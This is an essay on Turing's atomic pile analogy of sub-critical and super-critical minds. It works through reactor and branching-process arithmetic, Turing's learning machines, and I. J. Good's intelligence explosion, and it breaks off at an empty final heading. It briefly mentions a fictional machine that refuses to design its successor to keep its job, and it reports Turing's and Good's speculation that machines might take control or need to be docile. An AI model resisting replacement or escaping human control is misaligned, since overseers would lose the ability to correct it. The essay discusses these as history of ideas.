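# Turing's atomic pile analogy: sub-critical and super-critical minds

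## Turing's 1950 passage and the reactor physics behind it

The atomic pile analogy compares a mind to a nuclear reactor. People in the 1940s called a reactor an atomic pile because the first ones were piles of uranium and graphite blocks. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) used the comparison to ask whether a machine could do more with an idea than respond briefly and stop. In a small pile, a neutron from outside causes a burst of activity that soon fades. In a large enough pile, the activity can sustain itself and grow. Turing thought that a new idea similarly peters out in most minds but sets off a long chain of further ideas in a few.

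The paper appeared in the October 1950 issue of the philosophy journal *Mind*. Most people know it for the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. Turing proposed the game to replace the question "Can machines think?" and then replied to nine objections. The pile analogy follows these replies, at the start of section 7, "Learning Machines". Turing admits there that he has "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his own view, then gives what evidence he has.

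### Lady Lovelace's objection

Turing starts by returning to Ada Lovelace's objection, one of nine he considers to the idea that machines can think. In 1843 Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

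Turing had already answered Lovelace once, in section 6. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had no evidence of originality in the machines of her day, a weaker claim than that no machine could have it. He added that Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so if any digital machine can think for itself, the Engine could have imitated it with enough storage and speed and the right program.

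Turing also answered the variant objection that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him all the time. He blamed the objection on a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians, who assume that a mind which learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. His reply bears directly on the pile analogy because, if consequences take work to find, one idea can lead to another that nobody foresaw when the first was introduced.

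In section 7, Turing restates Lovelace's objection in a slightly stronger form, as the claim that a machine can only do what we tell it to do. He concedes in a later footnote that her own sentence does not contain the word "only".

### The passage

Turing first concedes to the objector that a man could be said to "inject" an idea into the machine, which would respond for a while and then "drop into quiescence, like a piano string struck by a hammer". He then compares the machine to an atomic pile of less than critical size. The injected idea corresponds to a neutron that enters the pile from outside and causes a disturbance that eventually dies away.

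The piano string and the atomic pile illustrate the same point until Turing makes the pile bigger. In a pile of sufficient size, the disturbance will "very likely go on and on increasing until the whole pile is destroyed", whereas no piano string, however long, gets louder and louder after a single blow. Turing presumably wanted both images because only the pile has a threshold.

He then asks whether minds show anything similar, and thinks that human minds do. Most seem to him sub-critical, meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, "less than one idea in reply". He considers a "smallish proportion" super-critical. In these minds, an idea may lead to a whole "theory" of "secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas". Animal minds seem to him "very definitely sub-critical". He ends the paragraph by asking, "Can a machine be made to be super-critical?"

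The text in *Mind* is a better source for quoting the passage than a much-copied reprint of Turing's paper. The reprint has "An idea presented to such a mind that may give rise to", where the stray "that" leaves the sentence without a main verb. It also drops Turing's hyphens.

Turing offers no evidence for any of his three claims. He does not explain how he would count ideas, how small a "smallish" proportion is, or what he had observed in animals. In the next paragraph, he compares the search for the "real" mind to peeling an onion. He then acknowledges that both paragraphs are "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than convincing arguments.

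### Why a bigger pile behaves differently

Turing's metaphor draws on nuclear fission. When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split into two roughly equal parts, releasing energy and some free neutrons. HM Treasury's *Statements Relating to the Atomic Bomb* (1945) credits the French physicist Frédéric Joliot and his colleagues with proving experimentally, in the spring of 1939, that fission releases neutrons. Their first experiments gave a figure of about three per fission. Each of these neutrons can in principle split another nucleus, which releases more neutrons.

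Whether the chain keeps going depends on what else can happen to a neutron. The second chapter of the Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, is titled *Statement Of The Problem* and lists four possibilities. A neutron may escape from the pile, uranium may absorb it without splitting, an impurity may absorb it, or it may cause a fission and so produce more neutrons.

The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces in the next generation. The fourth chapter of *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* explains it with 100 neutrons. If they produce 105 new ones, k is 1.05 and the pile can sustain a chain reaction, but if they produce 99, k is 0.99 and it cannot.

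Size enters through escape. Neutrons leave through the surface of the pile, but they cause fissions throughout its volume. Double the radius of a sphere and its surface grows fourfold while its volume grows eightfold, so there is half as much surface for each unit of volume and a smaller share of the neutrons gets out. At the critical size, production exactly balances all the losses. A standard approximation for a bare sphere of radius R is

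k = k∞ / (1 + π²M²/R²)

where k∞ is the value for an infinitely large pile and M is a length that reflects how far a neutron travels between its release and its absorption. Take k∞ = 1.05. A pile with a radius of 10M then has a k of about 0.96, and one with a radius of 20M has about 1.02. The boundary lies near 14M.

The formula also shows a limit that Turing does not mention. Enlarging a pile reduces only the escape of neutrons, because absorption happens throughout the volume, as fission does. In the autumn of 1941 Enrico Fermi, who was running pile experiments at Columbia University, reported a k of about 0.87 for an infinitely large pile of the design he was testing, so no amount of extra uranium and graphite would have made that design work. He needed purer materials and a better arrangement, and the Smyth Report records that nobody at the time could be certain of getting k above 1.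 Fermi's team did so in Chicago in December 1942. Turing's condition that the size be "sufficiently increased" is therefore enough only when the material is good enough. He does not say what the size of a mind would be, or whether adding more of the same could make a dull mind super-critical.

Readers of *Mind* in 1950 could follow most of this without a physics degree. The Treasury pamphlet, which went on sale in 1945 for fourpence, explained that the system must be large enough to keep too many neutrons from escaping, and described a reaction that might "run away". A New Zealand newspaper gave the same condition about size on 13 August 1945, under the headline *Story of Scientists' Great Achievement*.

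Laucht's *Atoms for the people* (2012) is about an exhibition that the Atomic Scientists' Association sent around Britain by rail in 1947 and 1948. *Nature* reported catalogue sales of over 50,000. One of the association's visual aids survives in the Science Museum Group's collection as *Illuminated wall panel illustrating a divergent chain reaction*, with many red perspex pegs. Forgan finds in *Atoms in wonderland* that much of the writing on atomic science in these years was aimed at an "intelligent layman", which fairly describes the reader Turing had in mind.

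By 1950, the

year of Turing's paper, Britain also had working piles, and people read about piles in the news. GLEEP, a small experimental pile at Harwell in Oxfordshire, went critical on 15 August 1947, according to Martin-Haugh in *A history of particle and nuclear physics at Harwell and RAL*. BEPO, a much larger pile on the same site, began operating on 3 July 1948 with a core of 25,000 graphite bricks, according to Magnox (2023), the company responsible for dismantling it. *Windscale Pile 1*, a British government web page, states that the first of two piles for making plutonium at Windscale, on the Cumbrian coast, was operating by 1950 and the second followed in 1951.

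### The arithmetic of injected ideas

Turing's definition of a sub-critical mind, less than one idea in reply on average, is the condition k < 1. The arithmetic of neutrons therefore carries over. Inject one idea. It gives rise to k ideas on average, these give rise to k² in the next generation, then k³, and the expected total, with the first idea included, is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

That comes to 2 ideas at k = 0.5, 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99.

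Lady Lovelace's objection is that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. Read strictly, this means k = 0, so an idea given to the machine leads to no further ideas. A machine with any higher k would refute this strict version, with its "only", but it would have to be super-critical to meet the test in Turing's closing question. A machine with k = 0.99 would return 99 further ideas, on average, for each one it received, and would still be sub-critical.

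Above k = 1 the sum has no limit. At k = 1.1 the expected number of ideas in the 50th generation is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. Near k = 1, however, a sub-critical mind and a super-critical one are hard to tell apart over a short time. Even after 50 generations, a mind with k = 0.99 has an average of 0.6 ideas still in play, and a mind with k = 1.01 has 1.6.

Averages also hide the part that luck plays in any single chain. The usual model here is a branching process, in which each item independently produces a random number of successors. Suppose that this number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counts of independent chance events, with an average of k. Let q be the probability that a chain starting from one idea eventually dies out. It dies out if the chains from all its successors do. With j successors the probability of that is qʲ, and averaging over the Poisson distribution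 gives

q = e^(−k(1−q))

When k is 1 or less, the only solution between 0 and 1 is q = 1, so every chain eventually dies out. If k is greater than 1, there is also a smaller solution, which is the probability that a chain dies out.

| k | Expected ideas in all | Expected ideas in the 50th generation | Chance that one idea starts a lasting chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005 | 0 |
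| 0.99 | 100 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1.1 | no limit | 117 | 18% |
| 1.5 | no limit | about 640 million | 58% |

Even a super-critical mind drops many ideas, so its response to a single suggestion is a poor basis for judging it. At k = 1.1, a third of injected ideas lead to no further ideas, and 56% of chains never reach a third generation. The chains that die out contain about 11 ideas on average, the same as the average chain in a sub-critical mind with k = 0.91.

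Turing was right to write that an idea "may give rise" to a theory in a mind, but his "very likely", for the neutron in the enlarged pile, is too strong if the pile is only just above critical. Under the Poisson rule, a single neutron has a 90% chance of starting a lasting chain only when k reaches about 2.6, far above the value in any working pile. The chance is even lower for real neutrons at the same k, because they vary mostly in whether they cause a fission at all. Suppose that a neutron causes fission 44% of the time and then releases two or three new neutrons with equal probability. The average is again 1.1, but the chance of a lasting chain falls to about 12%. In practice, a pile seldom receives only one neutron, which makes "very likely" reasonable. With forty arriving independently, the chance that at least one starts a lasting chain is above 99%.

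### Where the analogy is loose

The analogy assumes that ideas come in units, as neutrons do. Instruments can count neutrons, but nobody has one that counts ideas, and the answer to Turing's question can depend on how we divide them. If someone responds to a suggestion with a three-part objection, counting the objection as one idea puts the mind at the boundary between sub-critical and super-critical, while counting it as three puts the mind far above that boundary.

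Ideas also differ in worth, whereas neutrons of the same speed are interchangeable. A person who responds to every remark with ten trivial associations has a k of 10 but may never produce anything that deserves to be called a theory. Another person might have few ideas, nearly all of them good. Turing's example of super-critical thought is a connected body of ideas, and k does not measure connection. The branching process also leaves it out, because each item in the model acts independently, whereas two ideas often produce a third that neither would have produced alone.

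Turing's enlarged pile destroys itself, while his super-critical mind produces a theory, and he does not remark on the difference. The physics of the time was less dramatic than his sentence. The Smyth Report shows that by 1940 physicists thought they could probably control a pile with materials that absorb neutrons, and that a pile would probably limit itself as it heated up, though they were unsure enough to want the first trial in an uninhabited place. HM Treasury told the British public that a chain reaction with slow neutrons, as in a pile, would explode with not much more force than ordinary explosives. People who are full of ideas also stop eventually, because they get tired or exhaust the problem, but Turing's paragraph includes nothing that corresponds to the absorbers or the heat.

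## Turing's own answer: whether a machine could be made super-critical

Turing never answers the question that ends his paragraph on the atomic pile. He moves on to a second comparison, with the skin of an onion, and does not use the word "super-critical" again in the paper. The rest of section 7 mostly proposes a way to build a machine that learns. He developed the proposal in a lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), and in two BBC broadcasts, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951) and *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952). Together these texts suggest that he expected the answer to be yes, and why he expected it.

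### The onion

Turing writes that we can explain some of what the mind does in purely mechanical terms. We then say that this part is not the real mind, strip it off like a skin, and find another skin underneath. If we continue, we reach either the real mind or a skin with nothing in it, in which case the whole mind is mechanical. Turing does not say which he expects, but the rest of the paper leaves little doubt that it is the second.

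In a 1952 discussion with the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the mathematician Max Newman, Turing explained why people keep setting aside the mental operations they can explain mechanically and looking for the "real" mind beneath them. He said that once we can see cause and effect at work in the brain, we stop calling it thinking and regard it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work".

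The pile and the onion together suggest an argument that Turing does not spell out. Some human minds are super-critical. If human minds are mechanical all the way through, then some mechanisms are super-critical, and it is hard to see why nobody could ever build one. He defends neither premise. The argument also does not establish that a digital computer could be super-critical, because a computer moves in jumps from one definite state to another and Turing did not think that the brain does. In his May 1951 talk, he relied on the fact that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine whose behaviour can be predicted by calculation, but he admitted that the brain might not be such a machine. The physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics makes such prediction impossible.

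Martin Armstrong, reviewing that talk, complained that to say a machine thinks is to define thought as a mechanical process (quoted in Jones, 2004, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*). In his onion analogy, Turing invites the reader to define thought that way but gives no reason to, so his own description of the two paragraphs as "recitations tending to produce belief" seems fair. The logician Robin Gandy, quoted in Jack Copeland's introduction to Turing's paper, thought that Turing intended the whole paper more as propaganda than as philosophy. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, writes in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950* that Turing envisaged machine intelligence taking off at a "critical mass", but this goes further than the text, in which Turing only asked whether it could.

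Turing thought the only really satisfactory support for his views would come from waiting until the end of the century and playing the imitation game. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. In 1952 he estimated that it would take at least 100 years for a machine to stand a chance with no questions barred. But neither version of the game tests for super-criticality, because if most people are sub-critical, as he believed, a machine could imitate one of them perfectly and still be sub-critical.

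### Storage and programming

An atomic pile made of good enough material only has to be big enough to become super-critical, but Turing did not think size alone would be enough for a machine. He wrote that the problem was "mainly one of programming". He put the storage capacity of the brain at between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits, favoured the lower figures, and would have been surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10⁹, at least against a blind man. That is about 125 megabytes, or half of what he estimated for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The Manchester computer held about 165,000 binary digits, some 6,000 times less than 10⁹, but Turing expected engineers to make up the difference. Speed worried him even less, because parts of the machines already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

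Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day. He reckoned that at that rate about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket", so he wanted a quicker method. If each of them worked 333 days a year, they would produce 10⁹ digits in total, so he was apparently imagining that people would fill the whole store by hand.

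In the 1952 discussion, Jefferson said that it would take 20,000 or more Manchester machines to match the number of nerve cells in a brain, and that size was surely not the only thing that mattered. Turing replied, "It really is the size that matters in this case." This is compatible with his earlier remark, though it seems to contradict it. A computer with a bigger store can run programs that would not fit in a smaller one, but somebody still has to find the program. In May 1951 Turing had compared the task to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, where we could not get enough paper and would not know what to write on it if we could. Extra uranium needs no program, because its nuclei are ready to split.

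### Educating a child machine

Turing's quicker method was to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then teach it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and so would be easy to program. He assumed that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child. The first program would probably not be good, so the experimenter would have to see how well it learned and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He thought it should be faster than evolution because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

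The teacher would use rewards and punishments for part of the teaching. A punishment makes the machine less likely to repeat what it just did, and a reward makes it more likely to. Turing saw that this method can teach very little, because a pupil with nothing else to go on receives at most one binary digit of information per signal. A teacher who gave one signal every second, day and night, would need nearly 32 years to convey 10⁹ digits. Turing's example was a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, and is hit for every wrong guess. He therefore wanted other, "unemotional" channels, through which the teacher could give the machine orders in a symbolic language.

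In terms of the pile, the teacher is an external source. A machine that knows only what its teacher has put into it may know a great deal and still be sub-critical. To become super-critical, it would have to begin producing ideas from what it had learned, without further lessons. Turing came close to this thought in 1952. He said he had needed "a very great deal" of intervention to teach a machine one simple operation, but he hoped for "a sort of snowball effect", in which each thing the machine learned made the next easier. He believed that some of the things a teacher had planned to teach would start happening without special teaching, and that if they did not, there was "something lacking in the machine".

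This is probably the nearest Turing came to describing a super-critical machine in the broadcasts. But he did not report any such effect in his own experiments, and his example shows faster learning rather than new ideas, since the teacher already had the abilities in mind.

Turing also thought it wise to give the machine a random element, because guessing can be a good way to search. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. We could start at 51 and work upwards, or pick numbers at random until one works. Systematic search does better here, reaching the only solution, 81, on its 31st try, while random guessing takes 149 tries on average. But Turing said the random method suits problems with many solutions, and he expected learning to be such a problem, since a great many forms of behaviour would probably satisfy the teacher. In May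 1951 he said that a random element does not solve the main problem of how to program a machine to think. The machine still has to recognise when a guess is good.

### Who deserves the credit

If an educated machine produces something new, a critic can still credit the originality to whoever programmed or taught it. Jefferson made a similar point in the 1952 discussion when he asked whether Turing or the machine had been learning in Turing's experiments. Turing answered, "Well, I suppose we both were."

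In 1950 Turing had replied that the same doubt applies to people, since nobody can be certain that his own original work "was not simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". He used a seed again in May 1951, this time to stand for the program. He said that we can give a machine orders without knowing their consequences, just as we can plant a seed without understanding how it germinates. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated something. Douglas Hartree and Newman spoke in the same series of talks. According to Jones, Hartree accepted Lady Lovelace's remark, Newman had reservations about it, and Turing rejected what people usually take it to imply.

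Turing could also point to how little the teacher of a learning machine would know about its workings. Someone who uses a computer for calculation tries to keep a clear picture of its state at each moment, but the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". In his 1951 lecture, Turing described a strict way of teaching such a machine. A schoolmaster teaches it but is not allowed to know its workings in any detail, and the mechanic who built it keeps it running but is not allowed to teach. This guards against the mechanic arranging the lessons to build up a structure he had already planned, which Turing thought would be cheating, "almost on a par with having a man inside the machine".

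Turing's reply is a good answer to anyone who accepts that educated people can be original but denies that educated machines can be. It does not show that any machine is original. The pile may be a better analogy here than the seed. Whoever injects the neutron starts the disturbance, but how long it lasts depends on the pile, and we can measure that without deciding who deserves the credit.

### Output that never stops

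A machine can also surprise us without having any ideas. Turing had written a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. He was answering a different objection, that people cannot be machines because nobody can write down complete rules for their behaviour. The program is not super-critical, since it gives one reply and then waits.

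The machine could easily be made to run without waiting for new input by feeding each reply back in as the next question. It would then produce unpredictable numbers for years without developing any idea. If each reply depended only on the number before it, the sequence would eventually have to repeat, because the number of sixteen-figure numbers is finite.

Other programs keep producing new output indefinitely. One that prints the whole numbers in order has k = 1, since each number leads to exactly one more, and the chain cannot die out because no chance is involved. A program that lists the theorems of a logical system can derive "A or B" from any theorem A, where B is any statement, so each theorem has an unlimited number of successors. By a simple count this program is super-critical, but nearly everything it prints is useless.

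Turing raised a version of this objection in 1951. He said it would not be enough for a machine to make every true statement sooner or later, because a machine that made every possible statement would do that, and its verdicts would be "quite worthless". He wanted a machine whose statements deserved about as much attention as a person's, and he doubted that anyone could state this standard exactly.

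So k should include only the ideas worth having. If a machine produces n successors to each good idea and a fraction p of them are good, then k = np. With a thousand successors, of which one in ten thousand is good, k is 0.1. The machine can raise k by producing more ideas or by choosing better ones, and Turing's remarks on logic in the 1950 paper are about choosing better. At each stage of a proof the rules permit very many steps, and the choice among them separates "a brilliant" from "a footling reasoner". He expected the teacher to supply some of the principles for choosing and the machine to work out others. If people had to pick out the good ideas, they would be part of the pile, and we could not call the machine super-critical on its own.

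Newman pressed Turing on this in 1952, asking how a machine could invent a concept that its programmer did not have. Turing suggested that it could put words together more or less at random and give the combinations marks for merit. It might begin with something easy, such as grouping rain, hail, snow and sleet as "precipitation". He agreed that this would be "shockingly slow", but thought the machine might manage harder things later if it kept improving its methods.

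Braithwaite then objected that a machine cannot recognise a similarity unless its program specifies what to look for. Turing replied with a suggestion about analogy. A man who cannot follow the double negative may suddenly understand it when someone tells him it is like crossing the road twice, which brings him back to where he started. Turing guessed that the brain saves parts by using the same ones for two sets of ideas with the same logical pattern, and that a computer could do the same. This at least describes a way for one idea to set off another. When Braithwaite asked how a machine would do it, Turing conceded that he had "left a great deal to the imagination". Diane Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that this discussion of analogy was Turing's biggest change to the script before the recording.

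### Machines that sharpen their wits

In his May 1951 talk, Turing also said that a thinking machine might be cleverer than people, "and then where should we be?" People might keep such machines in their place, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but he thought the human species would still feel greatly humbled. If machines did surpass people, he thought it would almost certainly happen within the next thousand years.

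Turing was bolder at the end of the 1951 lecture. He said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could talk to each other "to sharpen their wits". He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Commentators disagree about how seriously he meant this.

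Turing does not mention the pile in the lecture, but his remark about conversation fits it well. Suppose an idea in one machine leads on average to 0.7 further ideas there. That machine is sub-critical on its own. If it is connected to a second machine of the same kind, and each idea also sets off an average of 0.4 ideas in the other machine, k is 1.1 for the pair. Two sub-critical piles placed side by side can similarly go critical because each catches some of the neutrons that escape from the other.

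The gain depends on the machines being different enough to have different ideas. Two identical machines with the same education might only tell each other what they already knew. A group of people can also be super-critical when each member is sub-critical, and perhaps most research depends on such groups. But human groups keep losing members who took decades to educate, which would not happen with Turing's machines.

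## Good's intelligence explosion and whether Turing's passage anticipated it

I. J. Good was a British statistician who worked with Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the war. He later predicted an "intelligence explosion", runaway growth that would begin once machines could design better machines. Several writers trace the idea to Turing's 1950 paper, where the atomic pile passage is the obvious candidate. Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that the two men discussed computers, intelligent machines and an automatic chess player at Bletchley. But Good's explosion and Turing's super-critical mind are different ideas, and Good's writings contain little evidence that he took his from Turing's.

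### The IBM lecture

Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) is a lecture he gave at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958, which IBM printed the following June. Most of it is about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed to learn to recognise shapes. Good listed the choice of a good name among Rosenblatt's main contributions, and noted that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems.

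At the end, Good supposed that somebody had built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million. People could set it to work designing an even better one, and an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. He thought this could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. The important thing, in his view, was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

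Good's next paragraph comes closest to Turing's language. He said a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was "somewhere near to the critical size". If so, only a short time would pass between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore wanted people to work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give everyone a chance to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain, if anyone managed it within a century, would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which puts it between about 1972 and 1988.

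Turing had also written of a pile "of less than critical size", but by 1958 the phrase was familiar from the newspapers, and Good used it differently. He meant the point at which a machine becomes useful, while Turing meant the point at which a disturbance can keep itself going. Good did not explain why usefulness should have a threshold. He may have expected little from a machine that fell slightly short of it because, as he had just remarked, a chimpanzee's cortex has almost as many neurons as a human's.

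### The argument, step by step

Good returned to the subject in "The social implications of artificial intelligence", a 1962 essay in an anthology that he co-edited, and then in a much longer paper. He finished a draft of the paper in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964, and it appeared in 1965 in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*. The argument that made it famous takes up one paragraph. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasons as follows:

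1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

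Step 1 only defines the machine, and Good's argument that people could build one is brief. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good answered that if people could build such a machine, they could probably make it ultraintelligent for twice the money. He thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

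Step 3 is open to doubt because it assumes that the machine is a better designer than the people who built it. If it is, and they built the best machine they could, then it can presumably design something better than itself, as long as something better is possible. But Good's definition compares the machine with any one man, and large computers are built by teams, so a machine could outdo every member of its team without outdoing the team as a whole. The machine also has to be willing to design a better one. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses because it does not want to lose its job. He replies that the machine could still improve itself little by little, by acquiring new equipment.

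Most of the difficulty is in step 4, where "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 100 on some scale, its redesign adds 10, and the next two redesigns add 5 and 2.5. If the gains keep halving, every machine is better than its designer but none ever reaches 120. If each machine instead adds 10 per cent to the ability of the one before, ability doubles about every seven generations and grows without limit. Good does not argue for the second pattern over the first.

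The proviso in step 5 is also odd, because a machine that will tell people how to control it is already fairly well under control. Leslie Pendleton, Good's friend and former assistant, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

### What Good cited

Good cites three of his own works in support of the explosion. Two are the IBM lecture and the 1962 essay. The earliest, less than two pages long, is his *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1951) in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*. Turing had quoted this book and agreed with Hartree, a physicist, about Lady Lovelace. Hartree wrote in it that whether a machine could in principle think for itself was "a stimulating and exciting question".

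Turing and Good were therefore both responding to the same short book within a few months of each other. That might explain some of the resemblance between them even if neither borrowed from the other. Good attaches all three citations to a single sentence that covers the better machines, the explosion and the human race being left behind, so the citations do not establish how much of the argument he already had in 1951.

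The 1965 paper's reference list has more than a hundred entries, 29 by Good himself and none by Turing. Good does not mention Turing in the IBM lecture either, although he acknowledges things that Norbert Wiener and John Griffith had told him in conversation. In the 1965 paper he credits Max Newman with a remark from 1946. So he did acknowledge informal debts when he was aware of them, which is evidence against a conscious debt to Turing. It is weak evidence, because two colleagues who often talked about intelligent machines during a war may not remember who said what. In a 1996 interview that Barrat reports, Good said he wrote the paper after looking into artificial neural networks. The long discussion of perceptrons in the IBM lecture fits that account.

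Good's 1965 paper does mention a nuclear reactor, but as an analogy for the cerebral cortex. Good was developing the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that a word or thought corresponds to a cell assembly, a large group of neurons active together for about half a second. Hebb's student Peter Milner had pointed out that if neurons could only excite one another, an assembly would spread until it filled the whole cortex. Good therefore proposed a central control that sends out more inhibition as the cortex becomes more active. He called the cortex the "cerebral atomic reactor".

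Good also compared an assembly to the gel that can form when small molecules link up into large ones. This process has the same kind of threshold as Turing's pile. Suppose that each molecule can form three bonds. A molecule that has joined the cluster by one bond has two left, and if each of these forms with probability p, it brings in 2p further molecules on average. Once p is above a half, that average is above 1 and the cluster can grow without limit. Good had published a paper on the mathematics in 1963 under the name of cascade theory, also called the theory of branching processes, and he suggested that it might apply to cell assemblies as well. He therefore had the mathematics to treat the intelligence explosion as a chain reaction with a threshold, but he did not do so in his paragraph on the explosion.

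### Multiplying ideas and improving designers

In Turing's passage, ideas multiply while the mind's multiplication factor, k, stays the same, just as neutrons do not make the pile any bigger. A super-critical mind could develop a whole theory of knots, for example, without becoming any cleverer.

In Good's argument, the machines' ability grows, and their number hardly matters. Each machine could design exactly one successor and then be scrapped. If we counted machines as Turing counts ideas, k would be 1 and the chain would not be super-critical, but it could still be an explosion by Good's standard.

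Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human being in every intellectual activity, so if some human minds are super-critical, as Turing believed, the machine must be super-critical too. But a super-critical machine need not be ultraintelligent, or skilled at designing machines.

Turing's super-critical machine would lead to Good's intelligence explosion only if some of its ideas were about how to make the machine think better. Somebody, or the machine itself, would have to put those ideas into practice, and the improvements would have to lead to further improvements that did not shrink too quickly.

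Suppose a machine starts with k = 0.9, so that each injected idea leads to 10 ideas in all, on average. One idea in a hundred is a workable improvement to the machine, and each improvement adds 0.01 to k. The first improvement takes 10 injected ideas. The second takes 9, because k is now 0.91, and the tenth takes only 1. After 55 injected ideas, k reaches 1, and one more improvement makes the machine super-critical. But if each improvement adds only half as much to k as the last, k never reaches 0.92, however many ideas people inject.

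Turing had some of these ideas. In section 6 of the 1950 paper, he replied to the claim that a machine cannot be the subject of its own thought by saying that a machine might help in "making up its own programmes", and that by observing the results of its own behaviour it could modify them to achieve some purpose more effectively. He called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". This passage comes five pages before the pile analogy, and he did not connect the two. He also did not suggest that a machine that improved its programs would become better at improving them, which Good's explosion depends on. In the 1951 lecture, he expected machines to overtake us quickly, but he described them sharpening their wits by talking to each other, not redesigning themselves.

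A 1952 remark by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch is closer to Good's idea than Turing's pile analogy is. McCulloch described John von Neumann's proposal for a machine that could collect parts from its surroundings and assemble a copy of itself. He added that, since the machine could learn, it could make other machines better adapted than itself, but he did not say that the better-adapted machines would be better at making machines.

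### Later readings of Turing

Writers who credit Turing with the idea of an intelligence explosion do not always say which passage they mean. In an online draft of *Intelligence Explosion*, Salamon and Muehlhauser ask how likely such an explosion is and what people should do about it. They list Turing's 1950 paper first among earlier discussions, ahead of Good's. But Turing addressed neither question in that paper, and his 1951 lecture would have been a better choice.

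Andrew Hodges's remark on The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook about machine intelligence taking off at a "critical mass" probably refers to the atomic pile. He adds that the logical consequence is machines that surpass human abilities as well as matching them. In Turing's passage, however, the ideas multiply while the intelligence of the mind producing them stays the same.

Other writers on superintelligence have claimed that Good echoed Turing's approach to creating it. The claim is fair if they mean the child machine. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement, and thought that teaching it would resemble teaching a child. Turing had proposed much the same in 1950. But this method of building an intelligent machine does not imply that an intelligence explosion would follow.

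Luciano Floridi's *Should we be afraid of AI?* traces the fear of ultraintelligent machines to Good's work in the 1960s, not to Turing's. The fear appears earlier even in Good's own work, since he had raised the possibility of human extermination in 1958.

Scholars also disagree about whether Turing meant his warnings. Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, describes newspapers of the 1940s that expected "the controlled monster" to become "the monster in control". She calls Turing's response to such fears "gentle mockery", though with "a serious edge". She draws on his 1951 talks and his remarks to the press, and does not discuss the pile.

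Oxford University Press's blog post *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018) makes a similar argument. It treats Turing's remark that pigs or rats might also supersede us as ironic because he cited *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satire. But the remark and the citation come from different talks. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes more of the pig-and-rat passage, in which Turing follows the joke with a contrast. He said that we do not worry about pigs and rats because we feel that they would need several million years, but "this new danger is much closer". He thought it could certainly make us anxious and called it "remote but not astronomically remote", though the blog post quotes only the word "remote".

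Gonçalves argues that the irony had a serious point, and that Turing aimed it mainly at intellectuals who feared for their own position. He finds the same argument in Turing's work every year from 1947 to 1951. This seems the better reading, since Turing probably would not have repeated the argument for five years unless he meant it. That does not make the pile passage a warning, however, because the super-critical pile is destroyed while the super-critical mind only produces a theory.

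### The critical brain

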